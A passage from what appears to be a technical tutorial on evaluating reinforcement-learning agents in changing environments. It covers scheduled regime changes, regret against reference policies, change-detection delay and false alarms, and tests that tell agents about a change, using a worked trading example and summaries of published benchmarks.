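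The drawback is that about 9.5% of the strong regimes end within 100 steps, which may be too soon for an agent to learn anything. Keplinger and colleagues use a semi-Markov chain, a more general process in which the duration of a regime can follow any distribution. An evaluator could use one to set a minimum duration of 300 steps, for example.

In either case, it's best to draw the whole sequence of regimes from the random stream for changes before the run, so that the log of regimes is complete before the agent acts. To remove one switch, the evaluator edits the saved sequence and reruns the world with the same signals and noise.

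### The trading problem with three switches

The following pseudocode extends the trading problem with a regime change, a signal with a half-life, and a temporary shock. The half-life is the time β takes to lose half its value.

```
# one random stream per purpose, all derived from one seed
signal_rng, noise_rng, change_rng, agent_rng = streams(seed)

# draw every time, even if its switch is off
regime_start = integer(change_rng, 800, 1200)
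decay_start  = integer(change_rng, 1800, 2200)
shock_start  = integer(change_rng, 2800, 3200)
save(seed, regime_on, regime_start,
     decay_on, decay_start, shock_on, shock_start)

for t = 0 to 3999:
    level = 1;  fade = 1;  flip = 1

    if regime_on and t >= regime_start:
        level = 0.4
    if decay_on and t >= decay_start:
        fade = 0.5 ^ ((t - decay_start) / 500)    # half-life
    if shock_on and shock_start <= t < shock_start + 20:
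        flip = -1

    beta  = 1.0 * level * fade * flip
    x     = normal(signal_rng)
    noise = normal(noise_rng)

    a = agent.act(x, agent_rng)
    r = beta * x + noise
    payoff = a * r - a^2 / 2

    agent.learn(x, r, payoff)      # the agent never receives beta
    log(t, level, fade, flip, beta, x, noise, a, r, payoff)
```

The program draws the start times of all three changes before it checks which changes are switched on. If it skipped the draw for a change that was off, turning off the regime change would also move the start times of the decay and the shock.

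Suppose the three switches turn on at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. With all three on, β at step 3,000 is 0.4 × 0.25 × (−1) = −0.1. Without the shock, it would be 0.1. The signals and the noise are the same in both runs, so the returns differ by about 0.2x for twenty steps and are identical at every other step. An agent that stays at b = 1 earns −0.6 per step on average during the shock instead of −0.4, so the shock lowers its total payoff by about 4. If the agent keeps learning, its positions may also differ after step 3,020. Any later difference in payoff comes from what it learned during the shock, because the returns are then the same in both runs.

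How much the agent loses from the shock depends on the other switches, because the environment multiplies the three effects. With the regime change and the decay turned off, the shock takes β from 1 to −1, and the same agent loses 2 per step, or 40 in total. If the shock instead subtracted a fixed amount from β, this agent would lose the same amount whether the other two effects were on or off.

### Changes that always coincide

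The effect of a known change can be impossible to isolate if the change never happens alone. In the CartPole example, the mass changes at every step and gravity at every third step, so gravity never changes without the mass. The pole is also always heavier later in the episode. If the agent drops the pole at step 30, the evaluator can't tell from a single run whether gravity, the mass or the length of the episode was responsible. To separate these causes, the evaluator can run four versions: neither change, mass only, gravity only and both. In NS-Gym, this can be done by deleting entries from `tunable_params`.

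The order of changes can cause the same problem. In the usual SEA order, the three changes affect 8.5%, 16% and 20.6% of the labels, so the largest change comes last, when the classifier has had the most training. A slow recovery from that change might be due to its size or to the amount of earlier training. Assis and colleagues also ran the thresholds in reverse, which puts the largest change first.

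### One dial that alters several properties

Changing the SEA threshold θ changes both the rule and how common each label is. A classifier that always predicts the more common label is right 68% of the time when θ is 8 and 54.9% when θ is 9.5. Part of any drop in accuracy between the two may therefore come from the change in label frequencies rather than from how well the classifier learned the rule. scikit-multiflow can keep the two labels equally common, but this changes the distribution of the examples. When θ is 8, half of them come from a triangle that covers 32% of the square, and when θ is 7, half come from one that covers 24.5%. The rotating hyperplane avoids both side effects because tilting the boundary leaves the distribution of the examples and the label frequencies unchanged.

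Even β in the trading problem affects more than the best position. With signal and noise both of variance 1, the variance of returns is β² + 1, so it falls from 2 to 1.16 when β falls from 1 to 0.4. An agent could detect the change from the smaller price movements without learning anything about the signal. The evaluator could raise the noise variance by 0.84 to compensate, but that would also make β harder to estimate. Evaluators often can't hold everything else constant, so they should work out the side effects in advance and record them.

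Changing the random seed is a particularly crude way to introduce a change. For four of the seven generators in her study, Komorniczak produced sudden changes by restarting the generator with a new seed. In a hyperplane generator, this picks new weights at random, so the experimenter doesn't control how far the boundary moves. The loan generator has a separate setting for its ten approval rules, so a new seed alone would produce new applicants under the same rule, and the log would record a change that hadn't happened.

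### Schedules an agent can memorize

If β always falls at step 1,000, an agent trained on many runs can learn to reduce its position at step 1,000 without using the returns. It would seem to adapt instantly. The evaluator can expose this by switching the change off. An agent that had memorized the schedule would still move to b = 0.4 at step 1,000 and earn 0.32 per step instead of 0.5.

In NS-Gym, the agent observes how many steps have passed since the episode began, so it could easily learn a repeated schedule. Training in the stationary copy prevents this, because the agent isn't exposed to the schedule before the test. Drawing new change times for each seed also helps, as long as every agent in a comparison is tested on the same set of times.

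A random schedule can also stop producing changes long before a run ends. In the CartPole task of Störck and colleagues, the force of each push starts at 10 and has a 0.00009 chance per step of decreasing by 0.225, down to a minimum of 0.9. Reaching the minimum takes about 40 decreases, or roughly 450,000 steps on average. The runs last a million steps, so the force is constant for more than half of a typical run. An average over the whole run therefore combines a period of adapting to change with a longer period of ordinary learning.

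### Worlds that respond to the agent

Two runs of the trading problem with the same random streams stay aligned, because returns don't depend on the agent's position. In an environment that the agent's actions affect, a small difference can make two runs diverge.

Suppose the probability of moving in the chosen direction on the frozen lake falls from 0.7 to 0.4, as in one of NS-Gym's tests, and the rest is split equally between the two sideways directions. Even if the program matches the random numbers of the two worlds as closely as possible, the agent still moves in a different direction on 30% of steps. The chance that both runs make the same first ten moves is at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. After that, the agents are usually on different squares and face different choices, so comparing them step by step is no longer very informative. The evaluator can still compare average scores over many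 pairs of runs.

The agent's skill can determine which changes it faces. In CartPole with a growing pole, an agent that fails at step 50 never faces a mass above 5.1, while one that lasts 200 steps has to balance a mass of 20.1. Keplinger and colleagues let episodes run for up to 2,500 steps, by which point the pole would have a mass of about 250 on a cart of mass 1. A schedule that counts episodes has a similar flaw, because better agents have longer episodes. *Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by placing every change at a fixed fraction of the total steps, so all the learning methods it compared faced the same changes at the same point in training.

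Some precautions keep runs comparable for longer. The program can assign each random number to a step, so that step 50 always uses the fiftieth number even if an earlier episode ended early. The evaluator can also save the complete state of the world and the agent just before a change, then continue from that point once with the change and once without it, so that any difference between the two runs arose after the change. To see the effect on the world alone, the evaluator can replay one recorded list of actions in both versions, though this removes the agent's response to the change.

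## Measuring the loss against the best possible policy

Comparing a run with a change to one without it shows how much the agent lost from the change, but not how much of that loss it could have avoided. Suppose that in the trading problem the signal strength β falls from 1 to 0.25, the signal's variance v rises from 1 to 2, and the agent keeps b = 1. Its expected payoff, v(bβ − b²/2), falls from 0.5 to −0.5 per step.

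The best possible payoff, vβ²/2, falls too, from 0.5 to 0.0625. Even an agent that switched to b = 0.25 at the moment of the change would have lost 0.4375 per step, so that part of the fall was unavoidable. The remaining 0.5625 is the agent's regret, which is the best possible score minus the agent's score in the same world. (How much of each part came from β and how much from v is a separate question, because the two changes act together.)

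For this problem, regret has a simple formula:

regret = vβ²/2 − v(bβ − b²/2) = v(b − β)²/2

The regret is zero when b equals β and grows with the square of the distance between them. If the agent already had some regret before the change, the evaluator should count only the increase.

The raw score alone doesn't show whether the world got harder or the agent got worse. If the payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the signal's variance may have halved, which leaves regret at zero. The world may also be unchanged while the agent's b has fallen to 0.29, which makes regret 0.25. A rising score can also hide regret. If β rises from 1 to 2 and the agent stays at b = 1, its payoff triples to 1.5, but the best policy would earn 2, so regret is 0.5.

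### A ladder of reference policies

Regret depends on which policy counts as the best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares the agent with the best policy in a chosen class, given access to the true environment. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems, also uses the best policy within a specified class. A narrow class makes the agent look better, so a regret figure is hard to interpret without knowing which policies were in the class and what information they had.

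The reference policy can also be given too much information. In the original trading problem with a noise variance of 1, a policy given the next return r in advance would take the position a = r and earn 1 per step on average, twice the most that any policy can earn by forecasting from x. Measuring regret against such a policy would count ordinary noise as the agent's fault.

An evaluator can use several reference policies at once, ordered from the best informed to the least. In World B, for example, a hidden variable w also affects returns. After the change, returns follow r = 0.5x + 0.5w + noise, and x no longer carries any information about w. Suppose the agent is also cruder than before, and takes the position c when x is positive and −c when x is negative. The average size of x is about 0.80, so if the slope of returns on x is β, this agent earns 0.80·cβ − c²/2 on average. Before the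 change, the slope was 0.9, and the agent learned the best c for that slope, 0.72.

| Policy, scored in the world after the change | Payoff per step | Shortfall from the row above | What the shortfall measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every parameter and sees w | 0.250 | | |
| Best policy that sees only x | 0.125 | 0.125 | Missing information |
| Best policy of the agent's type (c = 0.40) | 0.080 | 0.045 | A mis-specified model |
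| The agent as it was before the change (c = 0.72) | 0.029 | 0.051 | Outdated learning |

Each cause has its own remedy. Recording w could recover up to 0.125 per step, a model that adjusts its position to the size of x could recover 0.045, and relearning c could recover 0.051. Retraining the agent alone would leave most of the loss in place.

The agent may have kept learning since the change. If it has reached c = 0.5, it earns 0.074 per step, so it has recovered about 90% of what relearning c can recover. It could also score lower than its earlier version, like the trader that refitted b during a temporary shock.

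*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between missing information and poor learning. It splits the total distance between an agent and a policy that sees the full state of the world into two parts. The "learning gap" is the distance between the agent and the best policy that uses only the agent's own history. The rest is the "information penalty", which training cannot remove. In a control problem with noisy sensors, the penalty grows with the uncertainty that the sensors leave about the true state.

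Even the policy that sees only x has an advantage over a real agent, because it uses the true new slope, which the agent has to estimate. After n steps in the new regime, an ordinary least-squares estimate has an error variance of about σ²/(nv), where σ² is the noise variance. By the regret formula, that error adds about σ²/(2n) of regret per step. With a noise variance of 1, this is about 0.005 per step after 100 steps and 0.0005 after 1,000. Some regret just after an unannounced change is therefore expected even from an agent with no fault.

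### Building a world around its best policy

In the trading problem, a little algebra gives the best policy. In most worlds, the agent's actions affect later states, and nobody can calculate the best policy exactly. Researchers can then rank agents, but they can't tell whether the top agent is nearly optimal or all of them are poor.

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by first choosing what the lowest possible total cost should be from every state, then solving for an environment in which that choice is correct.

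In a small example, a machine is at distance s from its target. At each step, the penalty is 1.5s² for being off target plus a² for making a correction of size a, and penalties count half as much with each later step. Ignoring noise, the designer chooses 2s² as the lowest possible total penalty from s. The machine's next position is f + a, where f is the position it would reach without a correction. The designer then has to find f.

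The lowest total cost must equal the cost now plus half the lowest total cost from the next position:

2s² = 1.5s² + the minimum over a of [a² + ½·2(f + a)²]

The minimum is f²/2, at a = −f/2. So f²/2 must equal 0.5s², and f = s is a solution. In the finished world, the machine stays where it is unless the agent moves it, and the best policy corrects half the remaining distance at each step. Noise with a variance of 1 adds 2 to the lowest total cost without changing the best action.

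Starting from s = 10, the best policy has an average loss of 202. A policy that never makes a correction has a loss of 303, so its regret is 101. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same comparison in many dimensions, where the designer has much more freedom to choose the dynamics and can make them strongly nonlinear.

Ouerdane and colleagues applied this approach to a task in which the best action changes abruptly at a boundary. They trained five standard learning algorithms for 30,000 steps each. The best, SAC (soft actor-critic), had an average excess cost of 1.05 times the optimal cost, so its total cost was about twice the optimum. The worst, A2C, had an average excess of about 13 times the optimal cost. Ranking the algorithms alone would not have shown that even SAC was far from the optimum.

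These figures are approximate because the optimum is exact in continuous time, while the agents acted in steps of 0.05 seconds. It is also unclear whether the averages include a setting that fails the researchers' condition for a guaranteed optimum.

### Synthetic Monitoring Environments

Pleiss and colleagues also start from the best policy, but they build the reward directly from it. States and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. They construct each environment in four steps:

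1. They generate the optimal policy, a random neural network that turns a state into an action. Its layers spread the actions over the whole range from 0 to 1, and adding layers makes the policy more complex.
2. They generate the rule for the next state. It adds a random mix of the action's numbers and a fixed offset to the current state, then folds the result back into the range from 0 to 1. The folding keeps the dynamics from squeezing all the states into a small region.
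3. They set the reward by comparing the agent's action with the optimal one. If the numbers in the two actions differ by d on average, the reward is 1 − 4d, or zero if d is more than 0.25.
4. They start from a default setting and change one property at a time, such as the number of actions or how often the agent receives its reward.

The optimal action earns a reward of 1 in every state, so in the default setting the regret at any step is 1 minus the reward. An agent whose action is off by 0.1 on average earns 0.6 and has a regret of 0.4. This design makes regret easy to measure, but it also means that an agent never has to accept a smaller reward now to reach a better state later. The environments therefore can't test whether an agent is bad at such trade-offs.

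Pleiss and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.25 so that an agent would earn nothing by ignoring the state and always answering 0.5. But that answer is off by 0.25 only on average, and because the reward can't go below zero, steps with larger errors don't cancel the reward from steps with smaller ones. With the default four action numbers, spread evenly and independently, this agent would earn about 0.12 per step, so a score of 12 out of 100 is not evidence of learning.

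The researchers tested three widely used algorithms with 10 seeds for each setting. PPO learns only from its latest attempts, while SAC and TD3 also reuse stored experience. PPO handled long intervals between rewards best, but withholding small rewards reduced its performance more than that of the others. SAC was the most robust to large numbers of states and actions. TD3 did very well in simple settings, but its performance fell fastest as the number of dimensions grew. Since the researchers changed only one property at a time, they could link each weakness to a particular feature of the task.

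The optimal policy also specifies the best action for states outside the training range, so comparing the agents with it shows how well their skills carried over. The score for this comparison was 1 − d, without the cutoff. In the band up to 20% beyond the range, performance was 1.38% lower on average than inside it. In the furthest band, 80% to 100% beyond the range, it was 5.10% lower.

These drops are larger than they look, because always answering 0.5 already scores 0.75 inside the range. An agent that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 loses only about 5% of its score, but a quarter of its lead over that trivial answer. Pleiss and colleagues also urge caution about results far outside the range when agents cut off their actions at the limits. The optimal actions there can also be at the limits, so such an agent may match them without learning much.

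Knowing the optimal policy can also help researchers tell whether an agent failed because of bad training data or a weak learner. In another experiment, Pleiss and colleagues trained two algorithms on recorded data. When the data came from the optimal policy, both algorithms scored above 0.99 if that policy was simple, but only about 0.80 if it was very complex, which is little better than always answering 0.5. The recorded actions were optimal in both cases, so their quality could not explain the lower scores. The researchers suspect that 50,000 recorded steps were too few for a policy that complex.

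When the recordings were very noisy and the policy was simple, the policy that produced them scored 0.836. An algorithm that imitates its data scored 0.840, and one that also uses the recorded rewards scored 0.912. Here the data did limit the imitator, and the second algorithm partly overcame that limit.

### Trying every option

If an agent has only a few choices, the evaluator can find the best one by running them all. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated market that is about to crash. A language-model agent must either make a trader with borrowed money sell half its holdings before the crash or post a standing offer to buy.

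After the agent chooses, the program runs both interventions on the same eight repeats of the market, with the same random numbers. The score falls as the price drop gets deeper or longer and as the intervention causes more fees. Regret is the average score of the better intervention minus that of the chosen one, so no human or model has to judge the decision.

Lu and colleagues used regret to test whether agents make better decisions when they can experiment first. GPT-5.6 Luna made 48 decisions in 24 new markets under each condition. Its mean regret was 8.878 when it had only a description and some statistics from a run without a crash, and 3.785 when it could also test the interventions in a separately seeded copy of the market. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 1.0 to 9.5.

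The number of wrong choices fell from 18 to 11, and their average regret fell from 23.7 to 16.5. A count of correct answers would have shown only the first improvement.

The experiments may not account for all of the improvement. In a placebo condition, Luna had the same tools, but they always returned one fixed set of results from a different market. Its mean regret was 6.509, and the difference from its regret with real experiments was small enough to be due to chance. The same test included two other models, but many of their decisions were missing, so their comparisons remain unresolved.

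Regret in CrashGym is exact only for the eight repeats. Even if two interventions were equally good in the long run, one would probably do better over eight repeats, and an agent that picked the other would appear to have made a mistake.

In an earlier test on 24 other markets, Luna had a mean regret of 4.551, even with experiments. A simple program that saw the full laboratory scores of both interventions and picked the higher one had a mean regret of only 0.590. The full scores therefore contained almost enough information to choose well. However, Luna received only summaries of them, so its poor judgment may not explain the whole difference.

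Running every option soon becomes impractical. An agent that makes ten successive choices between two options has 1,024 possible sequences.

### When the task is impossible

A reference policy doesn't have to be optimal if the evaluator only wants to know whether a task was possible. Software engineers use differential testing, giving two independent programs the same input and investigating any difference in the output. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents with a tool named AIProbe.

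AIProbe generates thousands of varied tasks and runs a search program on each one. The program does not use the agent's policy. It tries sequences of actions in the simulator, looking for one that reaches the goal safely. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the search succeeds where the agent failed, and to the environment if no safe solution exists.

In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. It failed an average of 6,815 out of 10,000 tasks, but the search program found that all of these were impossible. The agent had solved all 3,185 of the others. Mehta and colleagues then removed the information about lava from the agent's model, and the altered agent failed about 2,138 of the tasks that could be solved.

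The comparison counts failures but doesn't show whether the agent's model is correct. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, agents with deliberately damaged models made fewer errors than the original agent. According to Mehta and colleagues, these agents flew faster and so happened to avoid the other aircraft.

A successful search proves that a task is possible, but an unsuccessful one may have been too short. In the game Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, the search ran out of time on 7,711 of 10,000 tasks, so it is unknown which of those were possible. It classified 817 others as impossible, while an exhaustive search with the same 30-minute limit confirmed only 20 impossible tasks. On the lava grid, the two searches agreed completely.

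The method also requires an environment where the same actions always have the same result. Mehta and colleagues could not use it to assign blame in a walking task, because small variations in the physics software made the outcomes unpredictable.

### When nobody knows the optimum

In a rich world, the evaluator usually doesn't know the best policy and has no search program that can find it. Keplinger and colleagues would like to take the best policies for the old and new worlds and compare their scores in the new one, but they note that the best policy for the new world is typically unknown. NS-Gym therefore offers two substitutes.

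One is "ensemble regret". The evaluator takes a set of policies that worked well before the change, runs them in both worlds and averages their new scores minus their old ones. Despite the name, this isn't regret, because it doesn't compare the policies with the best possible one. In the first example above, with one policy at b = 1, it gives −1, the whole fall in raw score, including the 0.4375 that no policy could have avoided. When β rises from 1 to 2, it gives +1, although the agent now falls 0.5 short of the best policy. It measures reasonably well how badly a change hurts existing agents, but it doesn't show how much better they could do.

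The other substitute does not depend on policies. It is the largest change in the probability of any move from one state to another. On the frozen lake, the probability of moving in the chosen direction starts at 0.7. The measure is 0.1 whether that probability falls to 0.6, which makes the lake more slippery, or rises to 0.8, which makes it less slippery. In the trading problem, a change in β alone would score zero, because β affects the payoff but not the next signal.

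An evaluator who doesn't know the best policy's score can still put limits on regret. The best policy must do at least as well as the best agent anyone has tested, and it can't exceed the highest score the rules allow. On the frozen lake, an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so no policy can average more than 1 per episode.

When Keplinger and colleagues lowered the probability of moving as intended to 0.4 without telling the agents, AlphaZero, which combines search with a trained neural network, averaged 0.06. ADA-MCTS, a search method that learns the new conditions as it acts, averaged 0.67. The best possible average is therefore between 0.67 and 1, and AlphaZero's regret is between 0.61 and 0.94, apart from sampling error. Even at the low end of that range, the more slippery ice accounts for only part of AlphaZero's low score.

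## Changed conditions: whether the agent noticed and whether it could adapt

On the more slippery frozen lake, AlphaZero scored far lower than another agent, so a better score was possible. Its score doesn't show whether it failed to notice the change or noticed but had no good response. A better monitor would help only if it failed to notice.

The trading problem shows how these faults differ. Suppose β falls from 1 to 0.4 at step 1,000 and stays there for the next 1,000 steps. The signal's variance is 1, so regret per step is (b − β)²/2.

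| Fault | What the agent does after the change | Regret per step | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the change | Keeps b = 1 | 0.18 | 180 |
| Notices late | Moves to b = 0.4 after 200 steps | 0.18, then 0 | 36 |
| Adapts wrongly | Moves to b = 0 at once | 0.08 | 80 |
| Can't adapt | Raises an alarm at once, but its b is fixed | 0.18 | 180 |

The agent that stops trading at once loses more than the one that reacts late if the new regime lasts longer than 450 steps, so reacting quickly isn't always better. The agent that missed the change has exactly the same score as the one that couldn't adapt, so the evaluator needs evidence besides the score to tell whether an agent noticed.

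Some agents have a built-in change detector, and the evaluator can log its alarms. For other agents, the evaluator can add a way to report a change. In a task from *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), the agent explores a world until one of its rules changes, then must select an action labeled "I found the change!". The agent loses points for selecting this action too early.

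Wang and colleagues asked the language models in AdaExploreBench to describe the hidden rule before and after it changed. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and in 65.6% of those for GPT-6-Luna. The models' descriptions were mostly correct but incomplete, so some models may have missed the change because they had never learned about the factor that changed.

### Delay, false alarms and recovery

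Detection delay is the time from the true change to the first alarm after it. A change is missed if no alarm follows before the next change or the end of the run. An alarm with no corresponding change is a false alarm. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts repeated alarms after the first correct one, because each could trigger an unnecessary response.

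Average detection delay can be misleading without the number of missed changes. One common measure, which Komorniczak calls mean time to detection, covers only the changes the detector caught, so a detector that catches only the obvious changes can look fast.

*Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) includes failed runs in its mean delay by counting each failure to adapt as a delay of the full period. It tested a cautious controller that adjusts its target only after the evidence has passed several checks. At decision 1,000, the share of positive cases fell from 0.35 to 0.15. In 94 of 100 runs, the controller did not get close to the new best target within the next 1,000 decisions, and the mean delay was 985 decisions. The six successful runs alone would have given a mean of 750. A similar controller without the checks failed in 81 runs, so the checks added to a delay that was already long.

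When the share later returned to 0.35, the cautious controller failed in only five runs. A likely reason is that in many runs it had never moved far from its original target. An agent that hardly adapts can therefore seem to adapt quickly when old conditions return.

Detectors have to balance delay against false alarms. Suppose the trader's monitor estimates β by averaging x·r over each block of 100 steps, and raises an alarm when the estimate falls below 0.7. With a noise variance of 1, about 3% of blocks produce a false alarm while β is 1. After β falls to 0.4, the monitor misses the change in less than 1% of blocks. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 almost eliminates the false alarms, but the monitor then misses the change in about 19% of blocks. After each miss, the agent spends another 100 steps at the wrong b, for a loss of 18.

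A badly chosen threshold can make a good detector slow. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the detector that best separated disturbed episodes from normal ones took an average of 271.9 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score it gave any normal validation data, and scores in disturbed episodes often stayed below that until late in the episode.

A change can also visibly hurt performance without triggering the detector. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the learning curve soon diverged from that of an unchanged run after the reward function changed. The detector raised an alarm in only one of three runs, long after the change.

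Recovery time includes both the time the agent takes to notice a change and the time it takes to adapt. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the lowest score after the change, then the first time from that point on that the score reaches a chosen target, and measures recovery time from the change to that moment. Recovery time is zero if the agent never needed to recover, and the whole remaining period if it never reached the target.

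This definition can mislead in two situations. If the target is close to the old score, recovery may be impossible. In the trading problem, the best payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.08, so even a perfect agent would appear never to recover. Setting the target at, say, 90% of the new best payoff avoids this. Noise can also put the lowest score late in the run. An agent that recovers after 100 steps but by chance has its worst score at step 900 would get a recovery time of at least 900. Averaging the scores over a window reduces this problem, and measuring the total regret after the change avoids it.

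Some changes need no response, so an agent that ignores them has not failed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changes in how often states occur or how the agent behaves from changes in the transition and reward rules, which can alter the best policy. They test for a change in the expected future reward of each action under the best policy. This test can still flag a change that needs no response, such as a fall in the variance of the trader's signal.

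*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of language-model agents that work in a computer terminal, requires each change in its tests to keep the task the same but break an assumption behind a strategy that used to work. If the old strategy still succeeds, the change is a poor test of adaptation.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to detection

Researchers often judge a change detector by the accuracy of a classifier rebuilt after each alarm. Komorniczak tested this method on synthetic streams with known change times. Her detector raised alarms at random, at a rate tied to the true number of changes. She compared eight measures of detection quality with the accuracy of five kinds of classifier.

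Higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes, and this was the strongest relationship she found. But the false alarm rate and the average distance from each alarm to the nearest change both got worse as accuracy rose. An evaluator who picked the detector with the highest accuracy could therefore end up with one that raises far too many alarms.

Using a random detector limits what these correlations show about real detectors. Raising more random alarms reduces missed changes but increases false alarms, so part of the pattern may come from the number of alarms alone. A real detector could reduce both missed changes and false alarms.

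The results also depended on the generator. With the loan-application generator, accuracy had almost no relationship to detection quality because the changes barely affected the classifier. The new seeds may have left the approval rule unchanged. Gradual changes also weakened the relationship, since a late alarm reduces accuracy less while many examples still follow the old rule.

### Telling the agent about the change

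An evaluator can test whether an agent notices a change by running it twice in the same changing world and telling it about the change in only one of the runs. If telling the agent raises its score a lot, it could adapt but lacked information. If its score stays low even when it is told, it has trouble adapting.

The result depends on what the notice contains. Suppose the trader estimates b from all the data it has ever seen, including 1,000 steps from before β fell to 0.4. Without notice, the old data keep b too high. After another 1,000 steps, b has fallen only to 0.7, and the trader has lost about 90.

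If the agent is told only that β has changed, it can discard the old data, wait 20 steps and refit b to the new data alone, which leaves a loss of about 6. If it is also told the new value of β, it loses nothing. So about 84 of the 90 comes from not knowing that β had changed, and the other 6 from having to estimate the new value.

Keplinger and colleagues ran a notice test in CartPole with a pole that gets heavier at every step. The agents included Monte Carlo tree search, which is a planner, and double deep Q-learning, which learns a value for each action and doesn't plan. A third agent, policy-augmented tree search, combines planning results with the values from an old learned policy. The scores are the average number of steps the agent kept the pole up.

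| Agent | With notice | Without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 702.7 | 149.0 |
| Policy-augmented search, 25% weight on the old policy | 1,392.2 | 109.4 |
| Policy-augmented search, 50% weight | 96.2 | 55.2 |
| Policy-augmented search, 75% weight | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| AlphaZero | 203.7 | 251.5 |
| Double deep Q-learning | 100.8 | 96.0 |

In this test, notifying the planning agents of a change meant giving them an up-to-date model of the world, including the pole's current mass. Tree search therefore didn't have to notice the change, measure it or update its own model, and its gain of 554 steps is the combined benefit of having all three done for it. If it had learned only that something had changed, it would have kept planning with the pole's original mass.

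The policy-augmented agents show that an agent can have the right information and still fail to use it. The agent with a 25% weight on the old policy had the best score of all. With 50%, it lasted only 96 steps, even though it had the same up-to-date model. The old policy had been trained on a light pole, and at 50% it apparently outweighed the planning.

Double deep Q-learning had 0.4 seconds to collect data from the up-to-date model and retrain. Its gain of 4.8 steps is small enough to be due to chance. Another agent lasted 1,392 steps in the same world, so much longer runs were possible, and the low score suggests that double deep Q-learning failed to adapt in the time allowed. It might have done better with more time to retrain.

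Equal scores can also be a good sign. On a frozen lake that became more slippery over the first three steps, a planner called RATS scored 0.71 both with and without notice, the best result of any agent tested. RATS plans for the worst plausible changes, so it may not have needed to know which change had occurred.

In some cases, an agent scored lower when it was notified of a change. Keplinger and colleagues write that AlphaZero performs exceptionally well with notifications, but in CartPole with the growing pole it lasted about 48 steps longer without them. Judging by the reported standard errors, that difference is too large to be chance. When the pole's mass changed only once, the results were inconsistent. With a new mass of 1.0, AlphaZero scored 230.8 with notice and 441.1 without, but with a mass of 1.5 it scored 902.1 with notice and 272.8 without. AlphaZero relies on a neural network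 trained on the original pole, and the mismatch between that network and the new model may have caused some of these differences.

Retraining an agent after telling it about a change can also spoil a policy that still works. In another test, the probability of moving as intended on the frozen lake rose from 0.7 to 0.8, which made the task easier. Double deep Q-learning scored 0.91 when left alone, but only 0.53 when it was told of the change and briefly retrained. The agent seems to have adapted wrongly, since its old policy was already good in the new environment.

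### When waiting is the right response

An agent that responds to a shock may have to undo its response soon afterwards. Suppose the trader's β flips from 1 to −1, and the agent needs d steps to notice any change and refit b. Each step with the wrong sign adds 2 to its regret. If the flip lasts L steps, an agent that keeps b = 1 accumulates a regret of 2L. One that adapts accumulates 2d before it switches and another 2d before it switches back, or 4d altogether. Adapting therefore reduces regret only if the flip lasts longer than 2d steps.

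With a delay of 15 steps, adapting to a 20-step shock leads to a loss of 60, compared with 40 for waiting. If the flip lasts 200 steps, the loss from adapting is still 60, but the loss from waiting is 400. The two cases look identical when the agent has to decide, so an evaluator shouldn't call a response wrong just because the change turned out to be short. A fairer test runs the agent through many short and long changes, in the proportions it should expect, and compares its average loss with that of agents that always wait or always adapt.

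To measure how an agent handles a temporary shock, a test has to return the environment to its earlier state during the run. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) does this in a test of prediction ranges, using simulated data with a baseline period, a shifted period and a return to baseline, each 800 steps long. After each change, it measures how long the share of outcomes inside the predicted range stays below 89%. The return to baseline shows how long a method's adaptation to the shifted period continues to hurt its performance.

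Some experiments described as shocks have no such return. *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2025) uses a synthetic market for options, contracts whose prices depend on how much a stock index is expected to move. For the shocked version, Zhang quadrupled the long-term part of the variance and doubled the short-term part, but did not change the rules that keep option prices consistent with one another. Zhang also froze the agents' learned model of the market, as if a company had kept using a model from calmer times.

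The higher variance lasted for whole episodes, so this was closer to a test of a new regime. It can show how an agent copes with unfamiliar conditions, but not whether it recovers when the original conditions return. A strategy that never traded earned 0.0191 per step on average, while the reinforcement-learning agents that Zhang trained to respect the pricing rules earned nothing or lost money. Zhang trained only one agent for each setting, so the exact ranking could be due to the random seed.

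Permanent caution also hurts performance. In *Stress-Aware Learning under KL Drift via Trust-Decayed Mirror Descent*, Nixon (2025) analyzed agents that adjust their decisions in response to a stress signal, such as a rise in market volatility. If the environment never changes but the agent keeps responding with constant strength λ, its extra regret grows at least linearly with time, reaching at least cλ²T after T steps, where c is a positive constant.

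The trading problem has the same quadratic cost. An agent that always takes positions 20% smaller than the optimum for β = 1, in case the signal has weakened, has b = 0.8. While β is 1, its regret is 0.02 per step. If β falls to 0.4, its regret is 0.08 per step instead of the 0.18 it would have had at b = 1, a reduction of 0.10. The smaller positions lower average regret only if the signal is weak more than one sixth of the time.

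Nixon also proves that a stress response can keep the loss after each switch below a fixed limit. The proof assumes that the signal arrives immediately after the switch and points in the right direction, so it doesn't address whether the agent would notice the change. Nixon compares this limit with the fixed minimum that ordinary learners lose per switch, but a maximum for one method and a minimum for another don't show which loses less. Nixon also reports simulations in which the stress response cut losses after a switch about tenfold. These are better evidence of an advantage, but Nixon doesn't give detailed figures.

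### Changes that watching cannot reveal

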